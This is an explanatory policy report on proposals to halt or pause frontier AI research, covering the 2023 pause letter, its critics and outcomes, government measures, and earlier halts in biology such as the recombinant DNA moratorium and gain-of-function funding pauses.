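# The case against halting AI research, and the claim that safety talk is a red herring

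## What a halt to AI research would mean, and five objections to it

A halt to AI research is any stop to the development of more capable artificial intelligence, from a pause of a few months to a permanent ban. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Many people oppose a halt, saying that nobody could enforce it, that it would sacrifice large benefits, or that it would make AI more dangerous. Some add that the debate, with its talk of human extinction, distracts from the harm AI already does and never leads to anything.

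Supporters of a halt argue that it would give safety researchers time they may not otherwise have. Nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) sets out the argument that safety research takes time, and that if developers have too little of it at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, they will fail and humanity will be destroyed. (Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself.) The stages may also get shorter, because AI models help to build their successors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's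 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the "intelligence explosion" he sees coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Carlsmith writes that if someone grants that humanity might need more time to survive, but rejects any serious restraint, then "our plan is to die" in the case where humanity does need it.

### How developers make a frontier model

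Most proposals for a halt target frontier models, the most capable in existence at any given time. Making one takes chips, data, a long training run and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. During pre-training, software shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine and test the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Last, they build a product around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developing a leading system from scratch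 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chips are the input to AI research that a government can most easily control. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and they sit in buildings that are hard to hide. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drew up to 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a government could also act through those companies.

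Know-how is much harder to control than chips. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less computing power, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stops, one with a tenth of its computing power needs methods ten times as efficient to catch up. That takes a little over three halvings, or about 27 months. A developer with a hundredth of the power needs about four and a half years. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the tenfold case could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. A halt would also slow the research, since researchers need chips for their experiments, while AI that automates the research would speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use control of chips to maintain a halt for at least a few years, but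 he has serious doubts that it could do so for decades.

### What people mean by a halt

As recently as 2020, hardly anybody in the debate over AI risk wanted to halt AI research. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, jokes that sceptics and believers alike held that "we shouldn't panic or start trying to ban AI research". By the autumn of 2023, there were enough proposals for a halt that even their proponents were confused. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a debate that year among forecasters and activists who all considered AI dangerous, reports that they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. One participant, David Manheim, concluded that many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters wanted.

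The broadest proposal would stop all AI research, including work on new algorithms that needs only modest computing power. This would close the loophole just described, but a government would have to monitor what researchers think about and try out, as well as what they build. Carlsmith calls the surveillance this would require "extremely scary in itself".

A narrower proposal would stop only the largest training runs. Participants in the 2023 debate more or less agreed that governments would do this by banning models that took more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) than, say, OpenAI's GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or regulate them. The limit would need constant attention as data centers grow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable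 of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A compute cap would also miss a lot of research. Final training runs for released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found shares of 12% and 23% at two Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

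Other people would ban only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and would allow today's products. Anthony Aguirre, whose proposal Carlsmith discusses, would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith suspects that the tools would deliver less than Aguirre hopes. Another practical problem is that nobody may know beforehand which training run will produce a banned system.

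Pacing is milder than any of these because it slows improvement without stopping development. Company leaders in 2026 mostly had pacing in mind, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic also wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause".

The effects of a rule also depend on whether it covers research or products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and half to serve its users. A research halt would leave ChatGPT running and might free up chips for it. A ban on products would let a company keep training models and using them in-house, so it would do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory. Existing models are already good enough for fraud and deepfakes, so a research halt would do little about either.

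A halt can be unilateral or coordinated. In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops whatever the others do. It needs nobody's permission but may achieve little, because a leading developer gains only as much time as its rivals need to catch up, and a developer that drops out leaves the dangerous work to whoever carries on. In a coordinated halt, rivals stop together and usually have some way to check on each other. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy, and offers an example with invented numbers. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is racing, you have good reason to race. But if your rival holds back, racing raises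 the risk from 10% to 50%, which you would accept only if you wanted very badly to win. It is therefore stable for both to race and also for both to wait, and each side's guess about the other can decide which happens. But this requires both sides to believe the numbers, because a government that thinks the danger is nonsense will race regardless.

A pause also needs a way to end. Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting", and finds green-lighting surprisingly hard between rivals. A national regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them confidential, but an international regulator would have staff from competing countries, so each government would assume that its secrets were leaking.

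### The five objections

Stated as separate claims, the objections are these:

1. Nobody could enforce a halt.
2. A halt would forfeit the benefits of better AI.
3. A halt would increase the danger that its supporters fear.
4. Talk of halting AI, or of extinction, distracts from harms that AI does now.
5. Such talk produces no action.

When discussing enforcement, people tend to confuse getting rivals to sign an agreement with catching those who cheat afterward. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles to signing. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But a refusal to sign is little evidence about whether cheats could be caught. The objection that a halt can't be enforced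 would be stronger if secret programmes had survived an earlier ban, or if people could train frontier models without big data centers. It would be weaker if earlier halts had held, or if inspectors could reliably detect a large training run. Russell answered the broader claim that nobody can control research by pointing to the agreements on gene editing. Those agreements disprove the broad claim, but they don't settle whether AI is a special case, since it involves far more money and military advantage.

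The objection that a halt would forgo AI's benefits depends partly on how large those benefits are. If existing models stay in use, the only benefits at stake are those to medicine, science and incomes that depend on models nobody has trained yet. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, concedes that even a perfectly run halt would involve some loss, and that waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the world loses in the meantime. The objection is therefore weaker if safety research advances quickly during the halt, and very strong if researchers learn nothing.

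The claim that a halt would backfire depends on particular mechanisms, which can be tested separately. The best known is compute overhang, in which chip makers keep producing during the halt, unused computing power accumulates, and AI leaps ahead when the halt ends instead of improving in steps that researchers can study. The effect is considerable if the factories keep running, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It mostly disappears if the halt covers chip production. *Pause For Thought* also describes the worry that the companies that care most about safety are the likeliest to stop, which lets the careless ones catch up. Carlsmith worries most that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere would hold a dangerous amount of power. Evidence that safety research stalls without newer models would strengthen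 the objection, while good results from studying existing models would weaken it. Much of the argument relies on analogy because nobody has yet halted frontier AI for long enough to find out.

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect in politics and the press. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.) In their version, talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame that debate around the future, and directs lawmakers' attention to systems that don't exist yet. These effects supposedly crowd out work on present harms. A critic who makes this argument has to show that the effects are real,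 that the talk caused them, and that attention is scarce enough that more for one subject means less for another. Budgets, bills and news coverage could provide the evidence. If spending and law-making on present harms grew while talk of extinction grew, that would weaken the claim.

Checking whether the talk produces action means looking for laws, treaties, inspections and cancelled releases, rather than signatures and speeches, and then working out what caused them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that a security breach at the company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Advocates of a halt can't simply take credit for that pause, because an accident caused it. The objection is also in slight tension with the claim of distraction, since lawmakers would have to pay attention to the talk without acting on it. The two claims could both be true,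 because a legislature can hold hearings on extinction for years and pass nothing.

### What a red herring is

A red herring is an irrelevant point that distracts from the issue under discussion. Annenberg Classroom's *Red Herring* gives the example of a speeding driver who says he shouldn't get a ticket because the police have worse crimes to deal with. He is right that there are worse crimes, but that has no bearing on whether he was speeding.

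Suppose someone complains that a company's hiring software discriminates against women, and the company replies that the real danger is superintelligence. That reply is a red herring, even if superintelligence is dangerous. It is the same mistake to answer the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone by saying that hiring software discriminates. The software may well discriminate, but that has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

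Showing that a topic is a distraction does not show that it is false. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on what AI systems will be able to do and on how people build and use them, and the answer would be the same if nobody ever discussed it. Distraction does matter for setting priorities. When a legislature is deciding what to work on in its next session, the complaint that this subject takes up all the time is relevant if it is true.

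### Who makes these objections

The objectors come from several camps. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024, and said that it takes the focus away from what matters now. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, wanted full attention on AI's current problems. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Free-market policy groups tend to stress the benefits that a halt would lose and distrust the regulators who would run it. Critics of the industry, such as the researcher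 Timnit Gebru, focus on present harms.

The people who make these objections disagree with one another. Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, but Clegg does not make that complaint. Critics of the industry generally want more rules for AI now, while free-market groups want fewer. People who warn that a halt would backfire often take the danger seriously, as everyone in the 2023 debate did, whereas Mitchell thinks it far-fetched. The objections can't simply be added together, because someone who considers extinction by AI a fantasy will give little weight to the argument that a halt would make it more likely.

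## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The open letter that started the public argument over a halt is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signatories had no part in writing it, and some disagreed with much of it.

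### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly.

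During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent experts would check that developers followed them. Work on smaller systems could continue, as could efforts to make existing systems safer and more accurate. Governments would create regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. The institute admitted that this would take longer than six months.

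The letter's main reason for a pause was the race between labs to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned of a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and said that unelected technology executives shouldn't be deciding such things. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and the letter replied that this point "is now."

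Over 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered the launch, and the count eventually reached 31,810. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak all signed. Pranksters added the names of some people who hadn't agreed to sign, and the institute had to remove them.

### Regulating products and leaving research alone

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both opposed the letter in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. LeCun's main objection was that governments should regulate products and leave research and development alone. He accepted that regulators could treat AI products like drugs, cars and aircraft, and withdraw any that did real harm. But he saw no point in slowing research, because it produces knowledge, including the knowledge that makes technology safer. He called the idea "a new wave of obscurantism". He also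 thought it was too early, because engineers can't design safety features for technology that doesn't exist yet. His example was the car, which at first had poor brakes and no seat belts and which engineers made safer over time.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who runs the institute, answered this kind of argument that September in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Tegmark wanted an equivalent of the US drug regulator for AI. Albergotti asked whether waiting for a finished system to test would be too late. Tegmark replied that this is why biosafety labs exist. He said a scientist who wants to make a deadly bird flu airborne needs permission for the research itself, because the virus could kill people without anyone selling it. Albergotti objected that labs leak anyway. Tegmark thought that was a reason for stricter rules, and pointed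 out that the United States had none for AI.

Ng partly agrees with Tegmark. He approved of the containment rules that biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975 for experiments combining DNA from different organisms, because a virus can escape from a laboratory, but he didn't think an AI could. The two men therefore largely agree that governments may sometimes regulate research, but disagree about whether an AI model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. If it can, a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent that harm.

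LeCun also undercut his own distinction. He complained that OpenAI had given up research, and said GPT-4 and its successors were product development. But the institute wanted to stop only training runs beyond GPT-4, at companies like OpenAI. If those runs count as product development, the freedom of research doesn't protect them. LeCun could still say that regulators should wait until a product reaches the public, but then he needs a separate argument that nothing bad will happen before then.

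Ng said that governments can order a company to shut down its servers, whereas even the most powerful government can't switch off a virus. This argument holds for a model that stays on the company's servers, but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta released Llama 2 for download three months later. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that nobody should release dangerous technology as open source, whether it is software or a biological weapon.

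Much of the disagreement was about dates. Ng talked about a journey of 30 to 50 years to human-level AI, and couldn't see what good a six-month pause would do. He has a point if the journey takes 50 years, since six months is only 1% of that, but it is a tenth of five years, and in that case the time might be very useful. Tegmark cited a forecast of 2026, and whether that came true depends on what you count as human-level. Ng's timetable looks worse. He thought it implausible "for decades or maybe centuries" that an AI could escape human control, but by 2026 people inside the leading companies were warning of an intelligence explosion. LeCun still doesn't believe that language models can reach human-level intelligence, so the company he left Meta to found at the end of 2025 is developing a different kind of AI.

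In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration spent two months limiting frontier models, "with few rules or transparency", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Governments can evidently keep a model off the market, but the companies had already trained these models, so the restrictions are little evidence of whether a government could stop the training.

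### Whether anyone could make the labs stop

Ng next objected that a pause was impractical, because competing labs in competing countries wouldn't slow down voluntarily. He thought only governments could make them, and that this would be even worse, because officials would be holding back a technology they didn't fully understand. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) repeated that a pause was unworkable without governments, and added that stoking fear of speculative risks distracts people from real ones.

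The letter's defenders agreed with its critics that a voluntary pause was unlikely. Tegmark said that many executives had privately told him they wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio suspected that many people in these companies were hoping for regulation, because ChatGPT had given less cautious companies an advantage. The institute therefore asked for a government moratorium as a fallback. Ng thought a compulsory pause would be bad policy largely because he thought the danger was remote, so this objection adds little for somebody who disagrees with him about the danger.

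Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, did not sign either. He thought that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that refused.

The Future of Life Institute answered the first complaint in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), proposing that the pause apply above a threshold of training compute. Lawmakers soon set similar thresholds for reporting. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists them as 10^25 operations under the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. So it was possible to set a threshold, though it moves as researchers learn to do more with less compute. When Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the trend toward smaller, more efficient models encouraged him, Tegmark said it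 made everything "even more scary".

The institute answered the worry about falling behind by saying that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is roughly right. If, as estimated, the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival would need about 60% of the leader's computing power to draw level in six months through better methods alone. But the institute had asked for *at least* six months, and by September Tegmark wanted the pause to last until models met agreed safety standards. That could take years, and the institute's argument doesn't hold for a pause that long.

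Geoffrey Hinton raised the same objection as Kurzweil, even though he had just left Google to warn people about AI. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes him as saying that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". His position had changed considerably by 2025, when he signed a later statement from the institute. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for building it.

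Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thought a pause was unworkable and unnecessary. In the institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, he, Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole argued that existing law could probably handle most of the problems. Civil rights and consumer protection laws already apply to algorithms, agencies can recall defective products, and courts can develop new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". The three also worried about China, and noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

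Tegmark called the China problem "overhyped". He said the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, because the Communist Party was terrified of a company building something that could overthrow it. He also thought cheating would be hard to hide, since the data centers use megawatts of power and "you can detect it from space". This is a decent reply for big training runs, but it assumes Chinese leaders see superintelligence as a threat to themselves rather than as a weapon.

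Thierer's faith in existing law is reasonable for harms that people can survive and learn from. Tegmark also wanted liability law for those harms, since he expected many "lesser disasters" along the way. But he conceded that a lawsuit would come too late in the case of extinction, and Thierer doesn't answer that case in his essay.

### The benefits at stake

LeCun, Ng and Thierer all thought a pause would sacrifice too many benefits. Ng said a model better than GPT-4 would improve everything people were building on top of it, including applications in education and healthcare. LeCun compared AI to the printing press. He said the Ottoman Empire suppressed printing and that part of the world became an intellectual backwater. Thierer and his co-authors described the Cleveland Clinic's use of AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and hoped AI would help control fusion reactors.

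Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what the letter proposed. The institute had said explicitly that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, but Thierer and his co-authors wrote that the letter's signatories wanted to freeze research on, and deployment of, "artificial intelligence (AI) technologies". The pause would not have affected a hospital's software for spotting strokes unless it needed a model larger than GPT-4. The Ottoman restrictions lasted for generations, so they don't show much about the effects of a six-month pause. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, went further than the letter and said there was no reason to think that vastly more powerful systems were necessary for benefits in medicine and science. Aguirre offered little evidence for this "tool AI" view, which Carlsmith doubts.

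Ng's version is harder to dismiss, because he was talking about the models that the pause would have delayed. If those models are valuable, getting them six months later is a loss, but even some opponents of the letter didn't think six months was a lot. Thierer, on the Technology Liberation Front blog, quotes an editorial in which Bloomberg's editors called a pause a disaster for innovation, yet found it "hard to see much harm" in a brief and partial one that made people think seriously about safety. They worried instead that it would grow into a general opposition to progress.

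They had some grounds for this. The institute wanted developers to hold off on powerful systems until people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The editors replied that nobody can be fully confident of that about any technology, and called the principle a formula for stagnation. They left out the next sentence, in which the institute said that the confidence should increase with the size of the potential effects, so a modest system needs less. But the editors are right that the bar is very high for the most powerful systems. The institute wanted these to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and it's not clear what evidence could establish that about a system nobody has trained yet.

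### What the labs and the signatories did

No major lab stopped because of the letter. In May 2023, during the proposed pause, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that its Gemini model was still in training (AIwire, 2023). Google released Gemini's results that December. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* puts the largest version at about 5 × 10^25 operations, against 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so Google was training the kind of model the institute had asked it not to train. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 models of roughly GPT-4's scale or above.

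OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). This looked a bit like compliance, but Altman gave no sign that the letter was the reason, and he complained that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". A lab can easily appear to pause when it is between training runs, which is one reason the institute had asked for a pause that outsiders could verify.

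Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month it came out. In June 2023 he said that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause and had just wanted to be on record as favouring one. The training run for xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, used about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Both the letter and the founding of xAI came up in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed, and Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The judge told Musk's lawyers that their client was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks,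 Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk was one of more than 30,000 signatories, and the people who wrote the letter had no AI company to help, so it was probably not a ploy to let him catch up. His behaviour fits Tegmark's account of the race rather well, in that even someone who says he wants everyone to stop would rather compete than sit out.

### What governments did

Governments were much more active than the labs. These were the main steps in the year after the letter:

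| What governments did | What became of it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2023: President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the US government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| November 2023: 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on AI safety, at a summit in Britain | More summits followed, but the US and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025 |
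| November 2023: Britain and the US announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models | Both governments renamed theirs in 2025 and dropped the word "safety" |
| March 2024: the European Parliament adopted the AI Act | The act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |

These measures are a lot more than nothing, but none of them made anyone stop training. The American order and the European act set testing and reporting requirements for developers, while the declaration is not binding. Six months after the letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". That was a little early to judge, since laws usually take longer than six months, but the American part of the record has since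 got worse, because the executive order lasted less than 15 months.

Tegmark credited the letter with a political awakening, including hearings in the US Senate and the British summit. He was not a neutral judge, and there were other causes. ChatGPT had reached a very large public a few months earlier, GPT-4 had just come out, and in May hundreds of executives and academics signed a separate statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell, who had signed the letter, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July and submitted *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December. Senators might well have invited him without the letter, since he had been writing about the subject for years.

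The best evidence that the letter had a direct effect is a statement published in April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act. They cited the letter, disagreeing with its "more alarmist statements" but accepting its core message that AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules in the act for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a global summit. The final act included such rules, and a summit took place, although Britain convened it. But the members wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had prompted them to reconsider their work, and they had been negotiating the act before the letter was written. The letter probably sped up their work and gave them something to cite, but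 they might have included foundation models without it.

It is even more plausible that the letter changed what people felt able to say in public, though this is harder to measure. Axios judged in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped to normalise deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the organisers had damaged their standing with the developers they needed to persuade by implying that only they themselves cared about humanity.

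Tegmark said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause, and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found much the same attitude among signatories within weeks of the launch, which suggests that his remark wasn't just an excuse after the fact. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small, and the people who replied may not be typical, but the interviews suggest that many signatories never judged the letter's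 success by whether a pause happened.

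## Earlier halts to research in biology

In 1974, eleven biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with DNA, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. This is the best-known case of scientists halting their own work, which no AI lab did in 2023. Two later halts in biology are also useful comparisons, because the US government enforced one by refusing to fund research and a scientist in China broke the other.

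### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put this recombinant DNA into *E. coli*. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and that Berg was annoyed but talked it over with colleagues and shelved the experiment.

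A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which worked with DNA from any two organisms. Scientists began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists were planning the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

Berg and ten others, including Boyer and James Watson, published their appeal on 26 July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that worthwhile research would suffer. They also asked for an international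 meeting early the next year, where the halt could be reviewed.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that many scientists were dismayed but that all of them complied, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody inspected the laboratories, though, so this shows only that no breach came to light.

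The moratorium was fairly easy to comply with. It covered a short list of experiments, and Grace found that the organizers had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. People knew that a meeting was coming. There were no products to sell yet, and academics gain little from experiments they can't publish. Many scientists also feared that politicians would write the rules if scientists didn't. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the research and could have cut off offenders' funding, but Grace notes that nobody enforced the moratorium.

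The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, puts attendance at 155, including 21 journalists. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their research hurt somebody. Grace reports that this frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on something the next day.

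The scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions to match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest called for lab coats and no eating, and the highest for airlocks and showers. Scientists would also breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying genes for toxins. Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organizers' document, but the great majority supported it.

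The halt ended because scientists had found a way to contain the organisms, even though they still didn't know how dangerous the organisms were. The weakened bacteria later proved hardier than expected.

In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grantees had to follow. Companies were free to ignore them, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety. In 1977 a university group in San Francisco used an unapproved plasmid while racing to clone the insulin gene. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. The guidelines themselves have lasted for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

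Berg and Singer report that scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Watson, who had changed his mind soon after signing, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. He was right about the danger, but nobody had much data in 1974, and delaying two kinds of experiment for seven months was a reasonable precaution. The 1976 rules were a greater burden, because they held up some research for years. Since there was no disaster to prevent, the case is weak evidence that a halt can prevent one.

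### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other pathogens to make them more infectious or more harmful, usually to learn how an outbreak might develop. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers then voluntarily halted their work. The halt lasted about a year.

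The US government imposed the next halt when it stopped funding new projects that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Scientist's *dual-use research* gives several safety lapses at federal laboratories as the background. The government also asked everyone already doing such work to pause, whoever was funding it, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since let 10 resume. The government lifted the pause that December and began to review proposals case by case.

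A government can easily enforce a halt on research by withholding funds, but only on researchers who need its money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new cut-off of funds for gain-of-function research, as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported, and implied that such work could have caused the Covid pandemic. The White House approved a permanent policy in July 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it covers only federally supported research so far, and officials will look into rules for private work.

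The policy is also much broader than the 2014 pause. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that it appears to cover all pathogens and bans funding for seven kinds of research, including any that would revive an extinct germ such as the 1918 flu virus. Offenders can lose their federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every project NIH had flagged since 2025 on hold until the agency had written detailed rules, which were due in November.

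Huxiu puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. The microbiologists' society ASM says some of the experiments had been standard and safe for more than 40 years. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

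Berg's group could describe the experiments it wanted halted in two short paragraphs because its members knew which ones worried them. The officials of 2026 had to define danger for a whole field, and their definition covered a lot of ordinary research. Anyone drafting a halt to AI research would also struggle to define what is dangerous, which is one attraction of a simple limit on training compute.

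### The norm against editing future children

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so any descendants inherit the change. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made such editing practical in the 2010s. The organizers of an international summit in 2015 declared it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries ban heritable editing outright.

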